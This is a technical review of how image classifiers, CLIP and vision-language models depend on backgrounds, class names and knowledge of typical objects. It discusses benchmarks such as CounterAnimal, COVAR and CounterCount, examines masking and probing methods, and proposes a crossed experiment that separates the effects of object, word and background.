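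The backgrounds to compare were chosen using CLIP's own accuracy. A ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M classified the photographs, with all 1,000 ImageNet class names as options, and an animal was kept if accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the "common" one and the one with the lowest became the "counter" one. This left 45 animals, with 7,174 common and 5,926 counter photographs.

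A "common" background is therefore one on which this model recognises the animal more easily, whether or not it is frequent in nature or in the training data. For jaguars, water is the common background and trees are the counter background. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky and 41.8% in trees.

| Model | Training | Common | Counter | Drop, in points |
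|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, used to choose the backgrounds | CLIP, LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP, OpenAI's data | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet labels | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP, OpenAI's data | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP, DFN-2B | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP, LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
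| ViT-L/14 | CLIP, DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |

The drop in the first row is probably too large, because the results of that row's model determined the groups. Picking the highest and lowest of several measured accuracies exaggerates the difference between them. The other models' results did not affect the grouping, and those models still did worse on the counter backgrounds.

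Larger CLIP models generally had smaller drops. More training data made little difference, but careful filtering helped, as the two ViT-L/14 models show. DataComp and DFN, which was used to train another model in the table, are both strictly filtered.

Wang and colleagues conclude that classifiers trained on ImageNet labels are more robust to these backgrounds than CLIP. With the same architecture, the classifiers' accuracy drops less, but they are also more accurate on the common backgrounds. The gap is smaller between models with similar accuracy on common backgrounds. ResNet-50 trained on labels and CLIP's ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B both score about 82% on common backgrounds and 66% on counter ones. Of the two ViT-B/16 models that score 85% on common backgrounds, the one trained on labels is still 4.4 points better on the counter backgrounds.

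The test also favoured the ImageNet classifiers because its backgrounds were selected to be hard for CLIP. Backgrounds selected using a ResNet-50's mistakes might reverse the ranking. Other tests provide evidence against the ranking. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) sorted the pictures in each ImageNet class by how strongly they contained accidental features. It then compared a model's accuracy on the pictures where these features were weakest with the accuracy predicted from its results on those where they were strongest. By this measure, CLIP became much less robust when it was given a new final layer trained on ImageNet labels. Dreyer and colleagues found a similar weakness in their linear classifiers.

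### Why contrastive training doesn't remove the correlation

Wang and colleagues support their results with a theorem about a simplified CLIP. Each picture has a class $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and a background $a$, which equals $y$ with probability $p$. The encoders receive one number for the object, with mean $y$ and variance $\sigma_o^2$, and one for the background, with mean $\mu_b a$ and variance $\sigma_b^2$. If $p$ is close to 1 and the background signal is strong and less noisy than the object's, then with many training pairs the error on pictures with the wrong background is at least about

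$$1-\Phi(\kappa),\qquad \kappa=\frac{\sigma_o^2+2-2\mu_b p}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma_o^2)^2\sigma_o^2+(2\mu_b p-1)^2\sigma_b^2}}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the background signal is twice as strong as the object's ($\mu_b=2$) and half as noisy ($\sigma_o=1$, $\sigma_b=0.5$), $\kappa$ is $-0.4$ and the model gets at least 66% of these pictures wrong.

The theorem assumes that the background predicts the class better than the object does, so it isn't surprising that the model relies on the background. It establishes that a contrastive loss doesn't by itself prevent this, but not how often real backgrounds predict the class this well.

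Wang and colleagues built a dataset of nine kinds of object on coloured backgrounds, in which 80% of the images in each class had the same background colour. Training CLIP further with its contrastive loss made it no more robust to changed colours than ordinary supervised training did. Mentioning the background colour in the captions did not help either, although it allowed the model to match the colour to the colour word instead of the object's name.

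### What else changes with the background

The fall in accuracy on CounterAnimal has other possible causes. Vultures spread their wings in the sky and fold them in trees. Arctic foxes and ptarmigans are white in winter and darker in summer, so the photographs on grass probably also show darker animals. *Concept Regions Matter* makes a similar objection about the poses of flamingos.

The study tried to attribute each mistake to the animal or the background, using its method of hiding one region at a time. Each region is a cluster of patches with similar vectors, and the method hides it by blocking all attention to it in every layer. If $s$ is the similarity between the picture and a label, and $s_k$ the similarity with cluster $k$ blocked, the cluster's share of the credit is

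$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j (s-s_j)}$$

The researchers calculated these shares for CLIP's answer and compared the important regions with object masks from a segmentation program. They counted an error as background-driven if those regions matched the background rather than the object. For the remaining errors, they used GPT-4o to assess whether the wrong class looked similar to the right one, as a siamang does to a chimpanzee. They call errors between similar-looking classes fine-grained confusions.

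A ViT-B/16 version of CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the common photographs and 46.6% of the counter ones. Background-driven errors made up 6.2% of the errors on common photographs and 7.3% of those on counter photographs. As a share of all photographs in each group, they rose from about 2.0% to 3.4%, which explains only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. Across both groups, 60.4% of the errors were fine-grained confusions.

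This calculation probably underestimates the background's effect. Suppose a polar bear adds 5 points to the score for "polar bear" and 5.5 to the score for "brown bear", and snow adds 1 point to "polar bear". The model answers "polar bear" on snow and "brown bear" on grass. The method would attribute the mistake entirely to the bear and classify it as a fine-grained confusion, even though the change of background caused it. This is because the method counts a background's support for the wrong answer, but not the loss of a background that supported the right one.

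Removing the background avoids this problem. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) did this by isolating objects with masks before classifying them. For two CLIP models, the gap between common and counter photographs stayed at around 10 points for one and 6 for the other, so most of the gap in these models must come from something else, such as pose, size or colour. Both are large models trained on filtered data, so the result may not hold for the smaller models with the largest drops.

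### COVAR and its eighteen models

*Concept Regions Matter* introduced COVAR, a dataset designed to vary one thing at a time. The researchers took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes, including birds, reptiles, airships and locomotives. They used an image editor to put every object into the same 20 settings, such as a beach, a railway track and a kitchen, so the setting no longer predicts the class. They then altered each of these 33,000 pictures in eleven ways, including shrinking the object, changing the viewpoint, rotating and cropping, which brought the total to 396,000.

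Changing the setting lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 by an average of 23.8 points compared with the original pictures. The drop was close to zero for some classes and over 50 points for others. The test had no control in which the editor redrew each object's usual setting, so the editing itself may have caused part of the drop.

The study tested eighteen CLIP and SigLIP models with all 1,000 ImageNet names as options. This selection gives their accuracy and the share of their errors that were background-driven:

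| Model and training data | Accuracy, new settings | Accuracy, smaller objects | Background errors, new settings | Background errors, smaller objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI's data | 47.9% | 22.1% | 14.0% | 38.2% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI's data | 52.2% | 25.0% | 15.6% | 33.9% |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp-1B | 55.8% | 24.2% | 23.6% | 50.7% |
| ViT-B/16, DataComp-1B | 55.7% | 27.2% | 14.2% | 30.5% |
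| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 32.6% | 15.7% | 30.2% |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 61.6% | 33.5% | 17.8% | 32.7% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/32, WebLI | 54.8% | 25.6% | 36.0% | 45.7% |
| ViT-H/14 at 378 pixels, DFN-5B | 65.2% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 30.4% |

Shrinking the object increased background errors the most, from about 7% of all pictures to 25% for OpenAI's ViT-B/16. This agrees with Bayes' rule, since a smaller object provides less evidence and the background should count for more. Changing the viewpoint lowered the same model's accuracy almost as far, to 26.1%, but the share of background errors barely changed, so most of those failures had to do with the object.

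Larger models were more accurate but still made many background errors with small objects. The study also attributes reduced reliance on the background to small patches and carefully filtered training data. The evidence for small patches is strong for the two DataComp models but mixed for OpenAI's, because the OpenAI model with smaller patches had a slightly higher share of background errors in the new settings. Filtering doesn't help consistently either, since the DataComp ViT-B/32 had a higher share of these errors than OpenAI's ViT-B/32.

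Some of the variation between tests comes from the classes rather than the models. *Spuriosity Rankings* measured how much accuracy in each class depended on accidental features for each of 89 models. The results for each class had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of quite different models. An average over all classes can therefore hide a strong dependence on context in the few classes that matter for a particular use.

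### When the mask causes the answer

A more direct test of reliance on context is to cover the object and see whether the model still names it. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, did this with classifiers that divide a picture into a grid and average the evidence. If $r_i$ is the network's vector for cell $i$ and $g_k$ the score that the final layer gives it for class $k$, the score for the whole picture is

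$$h_k(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_k(r_i)$$

Each term shows which class its cell supports. Karjauv covered the annotators' boxes around the objects, then counted the pictures in which at least one cell outside the boxes still had the right class as its top answer. This happened in 28.7% of ImageNet pictures for ResNet-50 and 37.9% for MaxViT, a network that combines convolution with attention.

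For a few classes, the figure stayed near 100%. MaxViT still detected basketballs in 98% of the pictures, apparently because of the players and the court, and bearskin hats in 98%, apparently because of the uniforms. However, one cell is an easy criterion to meet, and the model's prediction for the whole picture may be different.

Covering the object sometimes made a network more likely to find the object's class in the surroundings. For garden spider pictures, the share in which ResNet-50 found the right class outside the box rose from 33.3% to 66.7%. One explanation is that the network uses the web as evidence of a spider only when the spider is hidden.

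Karjauv checked this explanation on one picture. ResNet-50 originally labelled the cells on the web "spider web", but changed some of those labels to "garden spider" when a mask covered the spider. Karjauv then used an image generator to remove the spider and fill in the web behind it, and ResNet-50 again labelled the cells "spider web". When Karjauv put the same mask on this new picture, which contained no spider, some labels changed back to "garden spider". Masks of other colours had the same effect.

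In this picture, the web alone didn't produce the answer "garden spider"; the mask was necessary. It isn't clear why, and one picture isn't enough to tell how common the effect is. Without the spider-free control, the experiment would have looked like evidence that the network recognises spiders by their webs.

### Masking, inpainting and swapping

Masking reliably removes the object's pixels but adds an edge and a blank area, which were rare in the network's training data. A tight mask also preserves the object's outline, which is a cue. Inpainting avoids the blank area by filling it with generated background, but the generator may leave traces or add something that suggests the missing object. Swapping in another object also leaves no gap and directly tests sensitivity to the object, but the new object may have the wrong size or lighting for the scene.

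The safest approach is to use more than one method and to include a control in which the same kind of edit should make no difference. The control for masking is to cover an equal area of a picture that does not contain the object. For swapping, it is to paste in another object of the same class, as Xiao and colleagues did with backgrounds.

Tests that disturb the background require the same caution. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) describes a test that added noise only to the background of loggerhead turtle pictures. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 96.9% to 23.1%, CLIP's ViT-B/32 from 84.6% to 30.8%, and a ViT-B/32 trained without captions from 76.9% to 46.2%. The turtles themselves were unchanged, so the networks' classifications depended on the rest of the picture. But the noise itself may have caused errors, as the mask did with the spider.

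Experimenters can also remove a background inside the network, but the choice of layer matters. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran pairs of pictures with and without a particular background or accompanying object. At one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the picture without it. If the class's score is $s$ with the cue, $s'$ without it and $s_l$ after the replacement at layer $l$, the replacement undoes the fraction

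$$W_l=\frac{s-s_l}{s-s'}$$

of the cue's effect. With scores of 8 and 5, for example, a replacement that brings the score down to 5.3 undoes 90%. In most pairs, replacements worked in early layers but had little effect from somewhere past the middle of the network, typically 57% to 66% of the way through. By then, information about the cue had spread to other locations. An experimenter who removes a background only in the late layers could therefore conclude, wrongly, that the network doesn't depend on it.

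### Accompanying objects

An accompanying object can mislead a classifier in the same way as a background. In UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures from Li and colleagues' work on multiple shortcuts, each car appears against a background and next to another object. In the training pictures, both usually match the car's class. In Wang and Lu's tests, classifiers with standard training classified 98.3% of the cars correctly when both cues matched, but only 47.7% in the worst combination of the two.

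In ordinary photographs, the accompanying object may also be a correct answer. If a picture contains a spider and its web but has only the label "garden spider", the answer "spider web" counts as a mistake. Karjauv isolated this problem with drawings of three to five symbols, of which only one, chosen at random, served as the label. A model that names one of the visible symbols at random should match the label about 26% of the time, since

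$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac13+\frac14+\frac15\right)\approx 0.26$$

The two networks in the test scored about 26%. But 94% of the predictions from individual cells of one of them, a ResNet-18, matched a symbol that was there. Low accuracy on crowded pictures therefore doesn't prove that a network confuses objects with their surroundings.

Averaging can also hide a small object. Suppose a flamingo fills 4 of 49 cells. Each of those cells adds 10 points to "flamingo", and each of the other 45 adds 1 point to "lakeside". The averages are 0.82 for "flamingo" and 0.92 for "lakeside", so the network answers "lakeside" even though it recognised the bird in those 4 cells. This explains some classifiers' errors with small objects, but not necessarily CLIP's, because its vision transformers combine patches differently.

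CLIP also does poorly on crowded scenes. In *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested it on identifying every object from 80 classes in everyday photographs. Its average precision over the classes was 36.9%, compared with 78.5% for a ResNet-101 trained on the task. They found that CLIP concentrates on the most prominent object and treats the rest as context. Their method therefore gives CLIP random crops, in which a minor object can become the main one. For the same reason, an experimenter running a conflict test should match the objects for size and position before concluding that CLIP is biased towards one of them.

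### Training on swapped backgrounds

If a background misleads a classifier because it always appeared with the same class, a developer can break the link by swapping backgrounds between training pictures. Roder and Schweighofer automated this. They trained a small network to separate objects from backgrounds, using rough masks for a few hundred pictures, and used a generator to fill the holes that the objects left. While the classifier trained, the program resized, moved and rotated each object, then pasted it onto a randomly chosen background.

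In the hardest Waterbirds test, the training pictures showed waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land. With standard training, a ResNet-50 was 33.4% accurate on the worst combination of bird and background, and 68.4% accurate overall. Swapping backgrounds raised these figures to 92.2% and 95.1%. An earlier method that also edits backgrounds, but needs an exact mask for every picture, reached 79.1% on the worst combination. Common ways of varying the training pictures, such as blending them or changing their colours, did worse than standard training, with 15.9% accuracy on the worst combination.

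Swapping was less effective on the generated dogs. It raised the worst accuracy from 34.5% to 72.5% in one of the harder tests and from 51.3% to 64.3% in the other, but made no difference in the easiest test. CLIP, without training on these pictures, did better in both harder tests, with 90.3% and 79.9%.

The quality of the masks mattered more than the quality of the filling. Replacing the generated filling with the picture's average colour lowered accuracy by only a few points. Accuracy dropped sharply when masks missed part of the bird, probably because the missed pieces stayed in the background and then appeared in training pictures of the other class. Masks that included some background around the bird did little harm.

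A classifier scores better on these tests if it ignores the background, because the backgrounds are often misleading. The tests don't include blurred or half-hidden objects, for which the background would be useful evidence. A classifier trained to ignore the background might do worse on a distant animal in its usual habitat, so a developer who expects such pictures should measure any drop in accuracy before adopting this kind of training.

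## Class names and knowledge of typical objects

CLIP receives text in two ways. A word printed on an apple enters the image encoder as pixels, while the class names in the list of labels go to the text encoder. The list is the same for every picture, so a class name can't mislead CLIP about one particular apple the way a sticky note can. But a class name does draw on what the model learned about things with that name, such as that strawberries are usually red. Researchers have tried to use this knowledge to explain CLIP's answers, and have tested what models do when an object doesn't match it.

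### Classifying with descriptions

Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, wanted a classifier that could justify its answers. They asked GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, which visual features help to identify each class in a photo, and got short lists of colours, shapes and parts. They turned each item into a sentence that also contained the class name, on the pattern of "strawberry, which is red". CLIP's usual zero-shot procedure compares a picture with one sentence per class, but theirs averages over all the sentences $D(k)$ for class $k$:

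$$h_k(x)=\frac{1}{|D(k)|}\sum_{d\in D(k)}u\cdot v_d$$

Here $u$ is the picture's vector and $v_d$ is the vector of sentence $d$. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 58.5% to 63.0% for a ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, and from 73.0% to 76.2% for the most accurate version tested.

This looked like evidence that CLIP recognises attributes. If sentences about stripes and claws make it better at finding tigers, it presumably checks pictures for stripes and claws. Menon and Vondrick argued that people could learn why the model chose "tiger" by reading which sentences had scored highly. They also tested CLIP on the online game Wordle and the Ever Given, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal, both of which became widely known only after CLIP was trained. With descriptions, every picture of the game and the ship appeared in the top ten results. With names alone, CLIP found no pictures of the game and one of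 the ship, which had its name written on it.

The class name stayed in the sentences because descriptions are often relative. For example, a mouse's "long tail" is shorter than an elephant's "short tail". But with the name included, "Tiger, which has stripes" may score highly against a picture because of the word "tiger", whatever follows it.

### Nonsense in place of descriptions

Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, replaced the descriptions with random words and characters. Instead of a round shape, a waffle might have "foot loud" or "jmhj, !J#m". In another test, they drew real descriptions at random and gave the same set to every class. These are the results for ViT-B/32:

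| Text added to the class name | ImageNet | Average over eight collections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 57.3% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of the class | 63.1% | 58.6% |
| The same random descriptions for every class | 62.9% | 58.2% |
| Random words and characters | 63.3% | 58.6% |

Nonsense text worked as well as real descriptions, and the two stayed within 0.6 points of each other in two other versions of CLIP. The gain from descriptions on ImageNet was also only 1.1 points, compared with 4.5 in the original study, mainly because Roth and colleagues used a stronger baseline that put "A photo of a" before the plain class names too.

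They think that the gain comes mostly from averaging. As a simplification, suppose that a sentence about class $k$ has the vector $m_k+e_d$, where $m_k$ comes from the name and $e_d$ from the rest of the wording. The average over $n$ sentences is

$$m_k+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}e_d$$

If the deviations $e_d$ are independent and average to zero, the second term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so using 30 sentences reduces it to about 18% of its size with one. Any varied wording has this effect, whether or not it makes sense. Roth and colleagues also tried scoring each class by its best-matching description instead of the average. This should have helped if CLIP was using the content of the descriptions, but accuracy fell. The result isn't decisive, because a maximum is more sensitive to noise than an average.

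Added text can still help through its meaning. Putting a broad category before the name, as in "A photo of a food: a waffle", raised the average from 57.3% to 59.0%, more than the descriptions did. A category clarifies ambiguous names such as "boxer", which could mean a dog or an athlete. In *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024) designed a test to separate the effect of a description's meaning from the averaging effect. They also selected descriptions that distinguish a class from its nearest neighbours among CLIP's labels, and these improved accuracy on seven datasets.

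### Descriptions without the name

In July 2026, Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, made the opposite change. They kept the descriptions and removed the class names. They also tried choosing attributes by looking at images. For this they measured CLIP's similarity between ImageNet's training pictures and every description in Menon and Vondrick's pool, trained a linear classifier to learn which ones went with which class, and kept the top five per class. They repeated this with a larger pool of attributes. The second column below gives the results on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings of the same classes:

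| Text for each class | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | 55.3% | 31.6% |
| Name and GPT-3's descriptions | 59.5% | 33.8% |
| GPT-3's descriptions, no name | 15.5% | 9.6% |
| Five attributes from the same pool, chosen with images, no name | 19.4% | 10.6% |
| Five attributes from the larger pool, no name | 23.8% | 14.4% |
| Larger pool, no limit of five, no name | 45.5% | 19.4% |

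Removing the names lowered accuracy by 44 points. Gare and colleagues conclude that most of the accuracy comes from the names, so the gain from 55.3% to 59.5% isn't evidence that CLIP detected the attributes. Together with the results for nonsense words, this is convincing. It most undermines the promised explanations, because a high score for "tiger, which has stripes" doesn't show that the stripes affected the answer.

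Results on drawings also suggest that CLIP doesn't rely on the content of the descriptions. GPT-3 describes strawberries as red, but those in ImageNet-Sketch are colourless line drawings. If CLIP relied on the content, wrong descriptions like this should lower its accuracy, but adding descriptions to the class names raised it by about two points. However, that gain is an average over all classes, and many descriptions mention shapes and parts that are still visible in a drawing.

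The 15.5% accuracy is harder to interpret than the fall. It is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing, so CLIP can match some descriptions to pictures without the class name. But it also depends on how specific the descriptions are. Many animals have fur, four legs and a long tail, so even a model that recognised every attribute perfectly would confuse many of the 1,000 classes.

The rise to 19.4% shows that a better choice from the same pool recovers a little of the loss. But the selection learned from labelled pictures, which GPT-3 did not have, and it favours anything in the pictures that correlates with the class. If a certain fish usually appears in an angler's hands, a word that describes the hands could be selected.

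The 45.5% came from 16 labelled pictures per class. The larger vocabulary made most of the difference, since the GPT-3 pool reached only 18.1% with the same selection method and no limit, although Gare and colleagues credit the method. A high score also doesn't prove that the words' meanings matter. In a separate test, the group represented each picture by its similarities to 1,024 strings and trained a linear classifier on them. The classifier reached 71.1% with real attributes and 65.4% with random strings, so meaningless strings preserved much of the information needed to tell the classes apart.

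These results don't reveal a fault in the image encoder, because each picture has the same vector in every row of the table and only the text changes. The name "strawberry" works because training moved its vector towards those of strawberry pictures, and colour, shape, seeds or the bowl underneath could all have contributed to the match. CLIP might therefore use stripes every time it recognises a tiger and still match the phrase "has stripes" poorly. An experimenter has to change the stripes in the pictures to find out whether CLIP uses them.

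Gare and colleagues did this with the colour of 37 kinds of fruit and vegetable. They searched the web for combinations such as "green apple" and "purple lemon", and discarded irrelevant results. CLIP named 81.0% of ordinary pictures correctly but 51.3% of the new ones, where it often chose a class that matched the colour, such as "lemon" for a yellow aubergine. The group attributes the whole drop to colour, but some of it may be due to style, because the new set also contains sketches and drawings.

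### The purple lemon

CLIP can also assign a colour to the wrong object. Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *When are Lemons Purple?*, gave it a picture of a lemon beside an aubergine and had it choose one of five colours to complete the sentence "In this picture, the color of the lemon is". CLIP chose purple. When the sentence was about the aubergine, it chose yellow.

They repeated the test with 494 pairs of fruits and vegetables on a white background. CLIP was almost perfect when a picture contained one object, but did worse than random guessing when it contained two. In about 80% of the pairs, it gave the colour of the other object.

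Yamada and colleagues propose that CLIP treats both the picture and the sentence as unordered collections of concepts. Suppose a picture shows a yellow lemon and a purple aubergine, and a sentence gets one point for each concept in the picture that it accounts for. "Lemon" gets 2 points, one for the lemon and one for yellow, because lemons are usually yellow. "Yellow lemon" therefore also gets 2. "Purple lemon" gets a third point for purple, and perhaps part of a fourth, because purple suggests an aubergine.

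If CLIP's mistake depends on typical colours, it should disappear when the colours are untypical, whereas if CLIP were just looking at the wrong object, it should make the same mistake whatever the colours. To test this, the researchers generated pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a red lemon beside a green aubergine. "Lemon" no longer accounts for either colour, so "red lemon" and "green lemon" get 2 points each, one for the lemon and one for the colour. As predicted, CLIP chose the two colours about equally often.

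The control links the purple lemon error to knowledge of typical objects, but it also shows a more general fault. Although CLIP named the unusual colour in about 80% of pictures with a single object, it still couldn't tell which colour belonged to the lemon. It made similar mistakes about which parts belong to which object in computer-made scenes. The researchers examined 100 of its wrong answers to colour questions about ordinary photographs and judged that about half were of this type.

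### Pairings lost between the encoders

CLIP may call the lemon purple because its vectors record "lemon", "aubergine", "yellow" and "purple" without recording which colour belongs to which object. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but not Uni-Modally*, argue that the image and text encoders each record these pairings, but that CLIP loses them when it compares the image vector with the text vector.

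They first confirmed the failure with pictures of simple coloured shapes. Given a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped. It was right 56% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They then trained separate linear probes on the image vectors and the text vectors. Each probe predicted the colour of one shape, such as the cube or the sphere, from eight options. The test used combinations of colour and shape that were absent from the training data.

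The probes were right 96% of the time for images and 100% for text. Knowing only which two colours were present would give about 50%, so the vectors must contain information about the pairing. As a control, the researchers trained encoders to detect colours and shapes without linking them, and probes on those encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for text. The 85% makes the perfect score for text less impressive, but the gap for images is large. With more objects in the scene, accuracy fell gradually from about 90% to about 60% for images but stayed above 80% for text.

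The researchers also tried to make the matching use the pairings. They kept both encoders fixed and trained a matrix $A$ to transform the text vectors, which replaces the similarity $u\cdot v$ with $u\cdot Av$. The training captions included versions with swapped attributes. With $A$, CLIP became substantially better at choosing the right caption, for ordinary photographs as well as simple scenes. Since a linear transformation of the text can't add anything to the image vector, that vector must already have contained the pairing.

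The probes rule out the general claim that CLIP's image vector is only a list of concepts. However, they used simple synthetic scenes, not fruit with strong typical colours, so they don't establish how well CLIP encodes the lemon's yellow when an aubergine is next to it.

### Counting ears and legs

Models that answer in words can be asked directly about an atypical object. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) contains 554 pairs of generated pictures with the same background, lighting and viewpoint. One picture in each pair is normal, and the other has an altered number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. The researchers asked 16 models how many of the parts the subject had, with four numbers to choose from.

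The models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, although each human answer was the majority vote of 25 people, which hides individual mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the altered ones. A model that knows how many ears a rabbit has can answer correctly about a normal picture without counting, so a correct answer there doesn't show that it counted.

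Most of the mistakes came from knowledge of typical objects. The models gave the usual number for 39.1% of the altered pictures and another wrong number for 11.4%, so the usual number made up 77% of their errors. The pattern was similar when they had to write a number without being given options. Poor counting also contributed, since accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more.

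Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the class name wasn't the source of the problem. The models must have recognised the parrot from the picture and then recalled its usual features. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted, which made the subject harder to recognise, raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Warning the models that some pictures had unrealistic counts also added 4.3 points, and letting four models reason before answering added 3.8.

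In two models, Alzahrani and colleagues also found that attention to the relevant parts was stronger when the answer was right. Artificially increasing that attention raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points in the 14 models whose internals they could access. This is an upper estimate for the settings they tried, because they picked the best of twelve for each model. The models evidently had some visual information that they weren't using, but none of these remedies brought them close to human accuracy.

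### Blue strawberries

When objects are recoloured, models often answer from the picture rather than from what they know about the typical object. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, introduced Visual CounterFact, a collection of familiar objects in unusual colours and sizes. They changed the hue of 575 objects but kept the texture and shading, turning a red strawberry blue, for example. In the size pictures, a fly might be larger than a strawberry.

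Three models answered two kinds of question about colour. On questions like "What color is this strawberry?", they were correct for 82% to 84% of recoloured objects. On questions like "What color are most strawberries?", where the correct answer is red even if the pictured strawberry is not, their accuracy was 84% to 87% with ordinary pictures and 38% to 47% with recoloured ones. The models had learned the usual colours but often answered with the colour in the picture instead.

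In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed two models odd scenes and had them complete a sentence. Given "The wolf is howling at the" without a picture, both models favoured "moon", but they favoured "sun" when shown a picture of a wolf howling at the sun. Across more than 400 such cases, the models preferred the commonsense word only 27% and 24% of the time when they had the picture.

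To find out what determines the models' answers, the researchers identified 20 attention heads that favoured the commonsense word and 20 that favoured the word matching the picture. In one model, LLaVA-NeXT, they increased the first 20 heads' attention to the text and reduced the other 20 heads' attention to the picture, which raised commonsense answers to 74%. The opposite change lowered them to 16%, while the same intervention on 100 random heads had little effect.

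Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, tested five models on the recoloured objects. They asked about either the object's colour in the picture or its usual colour, and kept the pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly. Ablating fewer than 5% of the attention heads then changed 68% to 96% of the answers about usual colours, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the picture. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models follow the picture by default and need the ablated heads to answer from stored knowledge.

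The conclusion partly depends on how they found the heads. They compared two questions about the same picture, so some of the heads may respond to the question rather than settle a conflict. When they kept the question fixed and compared two pictures, ablating the heads found this way changed 1.8% to 40.6% of the answers about the picture. Both comparisons suggest that picture-based answers are more robust, but the second shows a smaller difference. Repeating the experiment with other kinds of odd scene gave the same pattern in all five models, though with only 17 to 33 examples each.

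The studies also seem to disagree about timing. Golovanevsky and colleagues read the model's answer at each layer and found that the object's usual colour often rose first and the picture's colour overtook it late. Lietzow and colleagues swapped internal states between the two questions and found that information from the picture took effect earlier than stored knowledge. The first study included many cases in which the model wrongly answered from the picture, whereas the second kept only correct answers from knowledge. The late change was also common only in LLaVA-NeXT, where the leading answer changed in 58% of colour cases, compared with 25% and 11% in the other two models.

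### Why the winner changes

Stored knowledge seems to win in CounterCount and the picture in the other studies. Much of the contradiction disappears when the questions are set side by side:

| Task, with an altered picture | Answer should come from | How often it did |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of "this" object | Picture | 82–84% |
| Colour of "most" such objects | Knowledge | 38–47% |
| "Usual" colour of such an object | Knowledge | 18–56% |
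| Completing a sentence about an odd scene | Either | 24–27% from knowledge |
| Number of parts on the subject | Picture | 49.5% |

In the second and third rows, the picture's influence counts as an error because the question is about objects in general. The sentence about the wolf doesn't specify which source to use, so "sun" is a sensible completion. Only the questions in the first and last rows are about the altered object itself, and their results still differ by more than 30 points.

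The remaining difference probably lies in the task. A strawberry's colour is visible all over its surface, but counting legs requires finding each one and telling them apart. Models also seem more likely to give the usual number when a change is easy to miss, as a missing leg is. In CounterCount, they gave the usual number for 64% to 67% of pictures with parts removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with parts added.

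Differences between models may contribute, since CounterCount used mostly newer ones. They can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 3 12B was tested on both counting and sentences. It preferred the commonsense word in only 24% of the odd scenes, but like every other model in CounterCount, it did worse when the number of parts was unusual.

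## One experiment that separates object, word and background

Most of the tests so far vary one cue or set two against each other. Testing every combination of object, word and background measures the effect of all three on the same pictures and shows whether one cue matters more when another is missing. The version below works on an ImageNet classifier or on CLIP.

### The pictures

The experimenter collects 200 photographs of single objects, 20 from each of ten classes, and keeps only objects that people can name without the background. A program cuts out each object and pastes it into three background photographs at the same size, angle and position. A teapot, for example, appears on a kitchen table (typical of teapots), on a snowy slope with no skis on it (typical of another class, skis) and against a plain backdrop (neutral).

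Every picture also has a small white card next to the object. The card is blank or shows the object's name ("teapot"), the name of another class ("banjo") or a pseudoword such as "blorit". The card is always present, as the sticky note was in Westerhoff and colleagues' study, so the card conditions differ only in the writing. Four cards and three backgrounds make 12 versions of each photograph, for a total of 2,400 pictures.

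When the word and the background both conflict with the object, they must suggest different classes. If the card on the snowy slope read "ski", either the word or the background could explain the answer "ski". Each class should also serve equally often as object, word and background. Otherwise, a model that answers "banjo" too often might seem to be following words.

*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026) used a similar arrangement but left out the words. Li pasted objects from eight classes, including cars, dogs and aeroplanes, onto eight kinds of background. Each object appeared once on every kind of background, centred and at a fixed size. Any two ways of pairing classes with backgrounds therefore used the same objects and backgrounds, and differed only in which class went with which background.

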